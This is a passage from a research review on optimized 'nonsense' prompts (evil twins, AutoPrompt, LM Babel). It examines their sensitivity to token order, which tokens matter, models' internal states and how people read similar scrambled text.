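| Gemma-2B | GPT-4's guess | 84% |
| Gemma-2B | Arbitrary tokens | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | Arbitrary tokens | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's guess | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4's guess | 25% |

Melamed and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order depends on the model family, and they report no significant difference for Vicuna. But their confidence interval for Vicuna's warm-start twins is 29 to 48 percent, which suggests that these twins were somewhat more sensitive than the natural prompts.

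The differences may come partly from the natural prompts. The Pythia models only continue text, and a shuffled sentence gives them a very different text to continue. Vicuna and Mistral's chat model can probably still recognize a request after its words are shuffled, so shuffling would do little to weaken the natural prompt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma is also a chat model and its results tend in the opposite direction. The Pythia tests also used descriptive sentences rather than requests.

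An earlier result suggests that searched prompts depend on order much more than human-written ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find ten-token prompts for RoBERTa-large on two inference datasets. On one of them, CommitmentBank, shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy from 68.3 to 54.2 percent. With a human-written prompt, accuracy fell only from 95.1 to 92.7 percent. The researchers were surprised that shuffling the human-written prompt had so little effect, since changing the order of words should change their meaning.

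But that prompt contained no words. Apart from the two sentences to compare and the blank, it consisted of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, and shuffling moved only these three marks. The researchers had also trained the whole model on examples in this format, while AutoPrompt left the model unchanged. A model trained on the task relies much less on the prompt. The experiment shows that AutoPrompt's strings depend on their order, but it is not a fair comparison with natural language. On the other dataset, MNLI, the searched prompts scored only 37.7 percent before shuffling, close to the one in three expected by chance, so shuffling could not lower their accuracy much.

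The fact-recall prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied in 2023 also lost most of their accuracy when shuffled. Every study that shuffled nonsense prompts therefore found that order has some effect, which rules out the simplest version of the keyword explanation.

### Which tokens matter in unnatural language

Unnatural language contains many words from a known original passage, so researchers can check whether those words are the ones that matter. Duan and colleagues deleted each token of a scrambled arithmetic problem and measured how far this moved the vector that Llama 3 8B computes at the last position of its final layer:

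importance of token i = length of (vector for the full string − vector for the string without token i)

They scaled the values so that the most important token in each string had a value of 1. Most tokens above about 0.2 came from the original problem, while most of the added tokens had lower values. This agrees with the Pythia experiments, where content words were typical of the tokens that remained, and function words and fragments were typical of those that could be removed with little effect.

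The measure records how much a deletion changes the model's internal state, but not whether the model still gets the right answer. A deletion could move the vector a long way without affecting the answer, or move it only slightly while removing a number the problem requires.

Duan and colleagues tested whether models could solve shortened arithmetic problems, with and without random tokens inserted between the remaining tokens. With 70 percent of the original tokens kept, four models solved an average of 20 percent of the problems without the random tokens and 21 percent with them.

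Models can therefore ignore a good deal of randomly inserted material, which has no function. The tokens of an optimized prompt are harder to remove because a search keeps whichever tokens raise its score, including those that only shift a few probabilities. It would be useful to delete only the added tokens from Duan and colleagues' optimized strings and ask the arithmetic questions again. If accuracy stayed the same, the added tokens would be unnecessary for answering, even if they had helped the model restore the passage.

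### Whether models use a simplified version of language

Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude from the similarities between nonsense and natural prompts that language models might rely on a simplified model of language. In a standard grammatical analysis, every word has a place in a tree and a function in the sentence. The researchers suggest that models do not always give every token such a function. Models may combine some keywords, a suitable last token and a rough indication that a number or name is present, and get the right continuation most of the time. The researchers compare this with image classifiers that rely on superficial patterns instead of the shapes of objects.

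The deletion results fit this idea, but they would also fit a model with a full command of grammar. Ordinary text is redundant, so a person who reads only "autoimmune", "immune cells" and "to" can use their knowledge of the language to guess that the sentence goes on to describe an attack on the body's own tissues. The same person may still use grammar when reading a complete sentence.

The short continuations may also make the deletions look less harmful than they are. The researchers compared only about eight tokens and never went past the end of a sentence. Without the critic's name, Pythia might write the same verdict on the film and then attribute it to somebody else. Comparing several more sentences would show whether the deleted words made a difference.

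Some of the evidence suggests that the models use grammar. Shuffling ruined both kinds of prompt, so the models were not simply adding up keywords. The importance of the last token may be partly grammatical, since "parents are going through a divorce" can follow "her" but not "the of". The models seem to use local order and a smooth transition to the next word most consistently. The experiments provide less evidence about whether they also use relations between distant words.

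A better test would make grammatical changes that should change the answer, such as swapping a sentence's subject and object or deleting "not", and count how often a model fails to respond. Deletions that shouldn't change the answer cannot reveal this failure. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models struggled with negated requests, such as a request for an incorrect example. This more directly supports the idea of a simplified model of language, though only for the models of that time.

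*Evil twins are not that evil* tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, using prompts from only one variant of GCG. Within the Pythia family, the number of unnecessary tokens rose with model size, from 1.2 to 2.9 in ten, but OLMo's two base models did not show this increase. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of a nonsense prompt a current model would need.

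## Measurements inside the model

Changing a prompt's tokens shows which ones affect the output, but not how the model processes them to produce it. The model might convert a nonsense prompt into the same internal representation as a natural prompt and then continue as usual, or it might reach the same output through different computations. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by recording models' internal activations.

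### Hidden states and how to decode them

A language model keeps one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two parts, and both add something to the state:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part contains thousands of units, each of which activates in response to certain patterns. After the final layer, an output decoder turns the last token's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

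The logit lens applies the same decoder to the state of an earlier layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Results for early layers can be misleading because training fits the decoder only to the final layer's states. An earlier layer may contain information in a form that the decoder doesn't pick up.

### Different prompts have different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never leave a standard language model in exactly the same final state. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof has four steps:

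1. Choose two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. The model consists of smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because someone could choose weights by hand that keep the two prompts apart. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state.
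4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't merge the two states either.

The researchers also compared the states for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in the final layer. They then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's hidden states without error, by trying candidate tokens at each position until the state matched. About a tenth of these prompts were random tokens, so the states preserve gibberish exactly too.

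The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. If a state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Llama 3.1 has more possible prompts than that at lengths above about 3,900 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a state. This limit doesn't matter for nonsense prompts of 10 or 20 tokens.

A natural prompt and its evil twin therefore have different final states, even though they lead to similar answers. This is possible because the decoder responds strongly to some differences and hardly at all to others. In a made-up example, a state has only two numbers, a and b. The score for "yes" is a + 0.01b, and the score for "no" is its negative.

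| State (a, b) | Distance from the first state | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0 | 0.89 |
| (1, −5) | 10 | 0.87 |
| (−1, 5) | 2 | 0.13 |

The second state is five times as far from the first as the third is, but it gives nearly the same answer as the first, while the third gives the opposite answer. Injectivity guarantees that different inputs produce different states, but those states may differ mainly in ways that barely affect the decoder's output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that an input generated to reproduce a model's outputs need not resemble the original input.

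A nonsense prompt and a natural one are expected to have different internal states, so the useful evidence is about how those states differ and whether the difference affects the model's output.

### A map of final states

Cherepanova and Zou recorded Llama 2 7B's final-layer state at the last token of successful LM Babel prompts, natural prompts and strings of random tokens. They then used a program called UMAP to plot the states in two dimensions, where the three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters. They took the gap between Babel and random prompts as a sign that Babel prompts have some structure, and the gap between Babel and natural prompts as a sign that the model processes Babel prompts differently from natural ones.

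UMAP is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, but it doesn't preserve the distances between groups. The map therefore cannot show whether Babel prompts are more like natural prompts or more like random ones. It also doesn't show which of the state's thousands of dimensions separate the clusters, or whether those dimensions affect the reply.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the pattern. The natural prompts all used the wording "Repeat this sentence:", which could put them in one cluster regardless of how the model processes other natural language. The decoder also predicts the next token from this state, so the clusters may partly reflect how the model is about to begin its reply. Successful Babel prompts lead to the target sentence, whereas random strings typically lead to a reply that the question makes no sense.

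### Units that respond to different kinds of prompt

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) makes the strongest claim that models process nonsensical prompts differently from natural ones. Kervadec and colleagues tested OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b on the fact-recall relations that Shin and colleagues had used for AutoPrompt. For each relation, they compared paraphrases written by people, five-token AutoPrompt strings, and soft prompts of five vectors. For example, to find a place's continent, a natural prompt put "belongs to the continent of" after the place's name. The AutoPrompt string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better.

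The researchers kept only relations for which every kind of prompt had at least one version with more than 10 percent accuracy. This left 21 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. These are the averages for OPT-1.3b:

| Measure | Natural | AutoPrompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
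| Share of attention values needed to reach 90% of the total | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

Lower entropy means that the model concentrated its probability on fewer possible answers. The last row measures how widely the model spread its attention over the input. On OPT-350m, this spread was 34.4 percent for natural prompts, 30.0 percent for AutoPrompt and 23.2 percent for soft prompts. On the larger model, the differences are tiny compared with the variation among prompts.

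To find out whether the prompts activated the same feed-forward units, Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was positive for more than 20 percent of the subjects they inserted. They then compared prompts for the same relation:

overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for either prompt

If two prompts each activate 300 units and share 100 of them, their overlap is 100 / 500, or 20 percent. Average overlaps ranged from 33 to 66 percent for prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 percent for prompts of different kinds.

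The gap may be smaller than reported. The procedure printed in the paper's appendix also compares each prompt with itself, which always gives 100 percent. There were about 6 to 10 prompts of each kind per relation. If the averages include these self-comparisons, a reported 33 percent would correspond to about 19 to 26 percent between different prompts of the same kind, which is within the range for prompts of different kinds. A reported 66 percent would still be well above that range.

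A second test avoids this problem. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize the kind of prompt from the active units, then tested them on relations left out of training. Accuracy was well above the 50 percent expected by chance at every layer, and usually very high, even though the classifiers used less than 1 percent of the units. Some units therefore respond to the kind of prompt regardless of its subject matter.

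Kervadec and colleagues also tried to find out what the characteristic units respond to. They selected influential units that were often active for one kind of prompt and rarely for the other two, and listed the words in Wikipedia that activated them most. For natural prompts on OPT-350m, these words included "why", "noticed" and "really". For AutoPrompt strings, they included programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator". The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit". But just four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt, which is too few to characterize a whole circuit, and on the larger model those units also responded to ordinary words such as "extreme" and "capital".

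The more basic difficulty is that AutoPrompt strings led to the right answer far more often than natural prompts for the same task, so some of the internal differences may reflect different answers. Others may reflect wording, since paraphrases of one sentence tend to share words. A French translation would be a useful comparison because it has different tokens but is still natural language. If its overlap with the English prompt were also about 20 percent, AutoPrompt's low overlap would be weak evidence that the model processes nonsense differently.

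### Twins compared layer by layer

Evil twins avoid the problem of unmatched outputs because the search selects prompts that have nearly the same effect as a natural prompt. In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues also compared each model's internal states for its twins with those for the original prompts.

They first tried to distinguish twins from their originals using the state at the last token. For each layer, they ranked the dimensions of the state by how much their average value differed between the two groups:

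difference in dimension j = average over natural prompts − average over twins

A simple classifier that used only the top-ranked dimensions was highly accurate. The researchers report near-chance accuracy in distinguishing natural prompts from other natural prompts, as expected, but also in distinguishing natural prompts from random ones. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, the second result is hard to reconcile with the separate clusters that natural and random prompts formed on Llama 2.

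A classifier may also succeed partly by detecting unusual endings rather than a special way of processing the whole prompt, because the last token strongly affects its own state. For example, one twin ends in a question mark, a closing bracket and a full stop, while its original ends in just a full stop.

To test whether the top-ranked dimensions mattered for the output, the researchers set them to zero and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. They expected fewer to stay the same for the twins, because twins are more sensitive to changes in their tokens. In most layers, however, the count was about the same for twins and natural prompts. For both kinds of prompt, removing the top-ranked dimensions changed more of the ten tokens than removing random ones.

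The dimensions that identify a twin therefore don't seem to be what makes it work. The research group's page at George Washington University describes another project in which removing the relevant information had a much clearer effect than it did with the twins. When the researchers removed directions in a model's states that corresponded to an intermediate step in sorting a list, the share of lists sorted correctly fell from 96.8 percent to zero.

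Melamed and colleagues also used the logit lens to decode next-token probabilities at every layer, then measured the KL divergence between the probabilities for the two prompts in each pair. In models trained to follow instructions, the divergence was small at first, grew in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few. Base models tended to show a larger divergence from the start but the same late drop.

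The pairs converge late partly because the researchers kept only twins that matched their originals well enough, so most pairs had to be close by the final layer. In instruction-trained models, the pairs may also start close because chat formats usually put the same marker after every request, and early layers have not yet added much to that marker's vector. Base models have no such marker, which would explain why their pairs differ earlier.

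The middle layers are more informative. If a model first converted a twin into the original request and then answered normally, its internal states for the two prompts should become similar well before the final layer. The logit lens shows no sign of this, although the states might share a meaning that the lens cannot decode in those layers. The same measurement on a request and its English paraphrase would show how much divergence is normal.

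### Unnatural language when the question arrives

Duan and colleagues found a different kind of convergence. They gave a model a natural passage and its unnatural version, each followed by the same plain-English question, and measured the distance between the internal vectors at each layer as the model processed the question. In the three examples they show, the distance shrank gradually, then dropped steeply at the tokens most relevant to the question. This drop is part of their evidence that models use the question to fit the keywords together.

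Some convergence would occur even if the model had not recovered the passage's meaning. These models process text from left to right, so a question cannot change the states already computed for the passage before it. The measurement must therefore include the states at the question's tokens, and those tokens are the same in both versions. The states for two unrelated passages might also converge if the same question followed both. Testing a random passage would show how much of the convergence comes from the shared question, and testing an unnatural version of a different passage would show whether the model had recovered this passage in particular.

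The researchers also decoded the internal states to see whether the model puts the keywords back in order. In one natural passage, Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice that many the year before. The unnatural version has the keywords in the order "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". Decoding the model's internal states for this version produced "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice sold twice sold last twice year sold".

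The decoded text contains "He sold" and "sold twice", as the original does, although the keywords have these words in a different order. But the decoder is built to predict the next word, and "sold" is likely to follow "He" in a text about selling, so the pairs may come from ordinary next-word prediction rather than from restoring the original sentence. The decoded text also omits the geckos and doesn't show in which year Brandon sold more of them, which is needed to solve the problem.

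Duan and colleagues add one example about grammar. They trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B to predict the grammatical tree of ordinary English sentences from the model's states, then applied it to their scrambled sentence about EcoGardens. Part of the resulting tree sensibly connects the company, "launched", "initiative" and a word for packaging. But the add-on produces a tree for any input, and the researchers chose which part to highlight. Comparing many trees with those for the original sentences and for shuffled words would show whether the match is better than chance.

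### Shared meaning or a different route

Together, the measurements suggest that models process nonsense differently from natural text through much of the network, but not that they have a separate system for it. The classifiers detect nonsense reliably, and the twins' decoded predictions differ from those of their originals in the middle layers. Yet removing the dimensions that mark a twin hurts natural prompts about as much as it hurts twins. The best evidence of a shared internal meaning is that unnatural and natural passages converge once the question arrives, but this comes from a few examples, without a random passage for comparison. The unnatural passages also contain most of the original words, so the finding may not apply to twins with hardly any recognizable words.

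Changing the model's internal states could test for shared meaning more directly. Researchers could record how a middle layer's state changes when "Name two ways to aerate soil." becomes "Name five ways to aerate soil.", then add the same change to the state for the nonsensical twin of the first request. If the model then listed five ways, and a random change of equal size did not have this effect, the model would probably be representing the number in the same form for both prompts. If the change worked only on natural requests, the model would be using a different process to answer the twin.

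## How people read the same kinds of text

Researchers usually call nonsense prompts unreadable because they cannot read the prompts themselves, and few have checked with other readers. A study has to give the same text to models and people to show that they process it differently. The closest any study of nonsense prompts comes to this is a small labelling exercise in *Evil twins are not that evil*. Most other human evidence concerns related material, such as scrambled sentences and misleading instructions.

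### Picking out the tokens that matter

Rakotonirina and three colleagues themselves labelled 1,971 tokens from their Pythia-6.9B prompts as important or unimportant for producing the model's continuation. They could see both the whole prompt and the continuation. For example, they marked "Railroad" as important in a prompt that led to "the city of Terre Haute, Indiana."

They then compared these labels with the number of substitutes each token had, which is small for key tokens and large for fillers. Tokens marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the other tokens, the main text gives a median of 15 and the appendix gives 35. The appendix is probably right, because 15 is also the median for all tokens together, and leaving out the important tokens should raise it. Among tokens that look like language, the medians were 2 for important tokens and 23 for the others, so the annotators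 did more than separate words from stray punctuation.

All four annotators agreed on 63 percent of a 50-token sample, and at least three agreed on 90 percent. The average numbers of substitutes imply that they marked about a third of all tokens as important. If each annotator had marked a third at random, all four would have agreed only about 21 percent of the time.

But the annotators were experts who had already seen the output. Once a reader knows that a prompt leads to "from the Greek Orthodox Church", it is easy to see why "Greece" matters. The labels therefore show that experts can partly explain a prompt after seeing its output, not that anyone could have predicted it. Readers might be able to predict the effect of some prompts, though. Many could have guessed that Pythia would continue a prompt consisting of several end-of-text markers and the words "European devastated 1941 prompted"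 with "the United States to enter the war."

### Scrambled sentences

Scrambled sentences allow a more direct comparison, because researchers know the original text. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) took sentence pairs from an inference test and shuffled the words in each sentence so that none kept its position. The model still had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither.

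RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6 percent of the original pairs correctly. The researchers made 100 scrambled versions of each pair, and for 98.7 percent of the pairs the model labelled at least one version correctly. This figure is not very informative, because someone guessing among three labels 100 times would almost always be right at least once. For pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their normal order, it also labelled an average of 71 percent of the scrambled versions correctly. This is a better measure of the effect of scrambling, and a model that ignored word order completely would score 100 percent on it.

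The words alone are often enough to judge how two scrambled sentences are related. RoBERTa correctly labeled "his at and metaphor the of were He operating associates n't level" and "his the and metaphor level the were He at associates operating of" as contradictory. A person could do the same without unscrambling either sentence, because the two contain nearly the same words but only one contains "n't".

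Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts in inference tasks. One labelled 58 percent correctly and the other 38 percent, with 33 percent expected by chance. The researchers conclude that people struggle with such text and that the models are not humanlike. But they used only scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, which guaranteed the model a perfect score.

RoBERTa had also labelled half of the 200 pairs correctly in their normal order. On these, the better expert scored 65 percent, while RoBERTa averaged 71 percent across all scrambled versions of such pairs. This comparison is rough because the scrambled versions differ, but it suggests a much smaller gap. The 20-point difference between the two experts also suggests that patience or strategy matters a lot. Sinha and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which untrained online workers labelled altered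 pairs correctly only 35 percent of the time.

RoBERTa's tolerance of scrambling was also easy to remove. The researchers trained a version to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91 percent, but the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98 to 33 percent. The model could therefore distinguish scrambled text from normal text, but its ordinary training had not required it to treat them differently. Unlike a person, who can object that a sentence makes no sense, a classifier with three labels has to choose one of them.

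### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A second line of research uses grammatical text that gives the wrong instruction or none at all. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, placed more than 30 texts between the two sentences of an inference question. Some were proper instructions, some asked for a different task, and some were unrelated, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

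Models trained on a few solved examples learned as quickly with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. This held even for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The solved examples could have taught the models the task regardless of the instruction, so tests without examples are more informative. T0++, a model trained to follow written instructions, scored 78 percent with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question about grammar would have scored only 52.7 percent.

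The choice of answer words affected the models more than the meaning of the instruction did. The models learned much more slowly when the researchers swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" or used "cat" and "dog" as the answers. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 points.

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would behave differently from models. They found it hard to imagine a person doing as well as T0++, which scored 72 percent when the only text between the sentences was a remark that Middle English had lost most of its inflections.

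They later tested this assumption with two colleagues in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), collecting responses from 597 online workers and excluding 93 who had finished too quickly. Each worker began with a single test question, so nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. When an instruction was misleading, the correct answer to it was always the opposite of the correct answer to the inference question. For example, in one passage, a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit is called a doe. The instruction is to judge whether the passage shares many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but the answer to the inference question is no because the statement is false.

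The table shows how often people and models answered the inference question correctly with two of the texts. With the misleading instruction, a low score means that they followed it.

| Text between the sentences | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about inflections (irrelevant) | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Question about whether the meaning is the same (misleading) | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

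People scored 79 percent even with the odd remark, so the assumption that they need a relevant instruction to do well was wrong. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 72 percent, because the researchers chose easier sentence pairs for the human study. The layout probably helped participants. They saw a passage, the remark, a quoted statement with a question mark, and "Yes" and "No" buttons, so the obvious question was whether the statement was true.

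People and models differed on the misleading instructions, which people generally followed and most models did not. Despite its score in the table, GPT-4 was closer to people across all the misleading instructions, but its results varied a lot. The models tested were from 2021 to 2023, so these results don't show how well current models follow such instructions.

A pilot study with students showed that people do not always follow instructions literally either, and can override a clear one when following it seems pointless. The students answered 32 questions in a row. One student was told to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the inference task. The student soon worked out what the researchers were really scoring and switched to that task. Another, who had to judge grammar and received no feedback, noticed that every sentence was grammatical and decided that "grammar" might include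 whether a statement agreed with the passage.

Given these results, high scores with strange prompts, including the irrelevant ones in *Spurious Prompts*, are not enough to show that a model reads differently from people. A person might also do well with such a prompt if the layout of the question reveals the task.

### Sentence structure and meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a familiar sentence structure can lead a model to answer even when the words no longer make sense. In their opening example, a model answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". They report that it gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

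In a controlled test, researchers trained three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences that link pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of link had its own sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then changed the wording and counted how often each model still completed the pair correctly. In one condition, they used the sequence from a different kind of link.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion, with another link's structure |
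|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% | 75% | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with antonyms barely hurt performance, although it should have changed the meaning. But random words with the same parts of speech ruined performance, so structure alone was not enough, and the example about Paris is a poor guide to the controlled results. The models seem to have needed both a familiar structure and words that still formed a fluent sentence.

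The researchers also designed the training data so that structure and subject were perfectly linked. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a shortcut, but not how much ordinary models depend on one. To measure this dependence, they tested models on tasks from an existing collection of instructions. OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on these tasks, judged the sentiment of short texts correctly 85 percent of the time with synonyms, 59 percent with paraphrases, 46 percent with antonyms and 15 percent with random words. On this task, antonyms, which change the meaning but keep the structure, lowered accuracy more than paraphrases, which do the reverse.

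The results for commercial models are harder to interpret. On an inference task, GPT-4o scored 89 percent when antonyms or random words made the instruction nonsensical, but only 44 percent when synonyms kept it sensible. Reliance on sentence structure would not explain this gap, because the instructions had the same structure. The scoring may have contributed, since it searched the model's reply for the correct label, and different instructions may have led to differently worded replies. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data those models had trained on.

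The study had no human participants. A person who had just answered hundreds of questions like "Where is Paris located?" might well answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", assuming the last word was a mistake. This is plausible because people have succeeded with irrelevant instructions. Testing people after the same practice would show whether only models ignore the antonyms.

### Sentences that models rate as likely

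Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and readers may judge the same text differently. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) examined how closely models and readers agree. They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

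Nine models predicted people's choices about equally well on randomly chosen sentences from Reddit, and even a simple table of two-word frequencies did fairly well. The researchers therefore looked for sentence pairs on which two models disagreed. At least one of the models must be wrong about such a pair, and human judgments can show which.

Some of the pairs came from a search much like the ones that produce nonsense prompts. The program started from a natural sentence and replaced words to lower its probability under one language model without lowering it under another. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was improbable under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. Reversing the models' roles gave "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

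GPT-2 agreed with people best overall, but it made severe mistakes. It gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.5 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" one of −64.9. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 rated the first sentence roughly 40 billion times more probable than the second. All ten people who saw the pair chose the second.

The researchers also paired natural sentences with altered versions to which a model assigned an equal or higher probability. If the models' probabilities matched human judgment, people should have chosen the altered versions at least half the time. Instead, people systematically preferred the natural sentences for every model tested.

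These altered sentences are almost the reverse of nonsense prompts. GPT-2 assigned the antelope sentence much too high a probability, while language models assign nonsense prompts about as low a probability as random text. That low probability matches readers' judgment that nonsense prompts are abnormal, so it is surprising that models still respond to them in specific ways. The findings also suggest that people should judge the results when a search includes a fluency term to make prompts readable, because minimizing perplexity may produce sentences that score as fluent but don't read that way to people.

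Golan and colleagues used only short English sentences and tested no model newer than ELECTRA (2020). More capable models may match human judgments of the same sentence pairs more closely, but a new search aimed at those models could find different mistakes.

### Guessing how a machine will label a picture

Researchers have tested whether people can predict how a computer will label adversarial images, but this kind of test is missing for nonsense prompts. In the image experiment mentioned earlier, from *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), people guessed the computer's labels at rates well above chance.

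People could decipher some images but not others, and the researchers had not known in advance which. The average can therefore be above chance even if many images are meaningless to people, and a different selection of images could give a much higher or lower figure. The possible answers also affect the result. If people choose from a short list of labels, a vague resemblance in colour or texture may be enough to rule out the wrong ones, even if nobody would have thought of the right label unprompted.

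People were also significantly more accurate on the last trial than on the first. Familiarity with such images evidently helps, so first reactions may understate what people can learn to recognize. The researchers suggest that people may always have to check images before anyone can call them truly adversarial, and the same rule would suit nonsense prompts.

### A blind reading test

The equivalent test for language would show people a nonsense prompt without the model's answer and ask them what it requests. Rakotonirina and colleagues did not run this test, since their annotators saw the model's continuations. Their survey of earlier work on such prompts does not describe one either.

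Evil twins would suit a test of human readers because each has a known original. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", one group would see the twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Another would see only the meaningful words in shuffled order, such as "soil two ways aerate", and a third would see those words among random tokens. Participants would pick the original from ten requests, including close alternatives such as "Name two reasons to aerate soil.", so that recognizing the topic would not be enough. The model should answer the same multiple-choice question.

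If people did as well with the twin as with the shuffled keywords, the surrounding gibberish would not be hiding the request from them. If they did worse, the third group's results would show whether random tokens have the same effect or optimized ones are especially confusing. With 200 independent answers per group, a difference of about ten percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance.

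The choice of participants would matter, since "két" helps only a reader who knows Hungarian. Researchers could test people who know several languages, or supply a dictionary, to separate a lack of vocabulary from a difference in how people and models read. Participants should get some practice, because models are exposed to plenty of damaged text. They should also have to guess even when a prompt seems meaningless, because models often answer such text anyway.

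The most informative prompts would be those with almost no recognizable keywords, such as the 19-word twin that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". It imitates a sentence about Tom and others playing together in the grass. If practised readers could not pick out that sentence but the model could, foreign words or broken spelling could not easily explain the difference, because every token in the string is a whole word.
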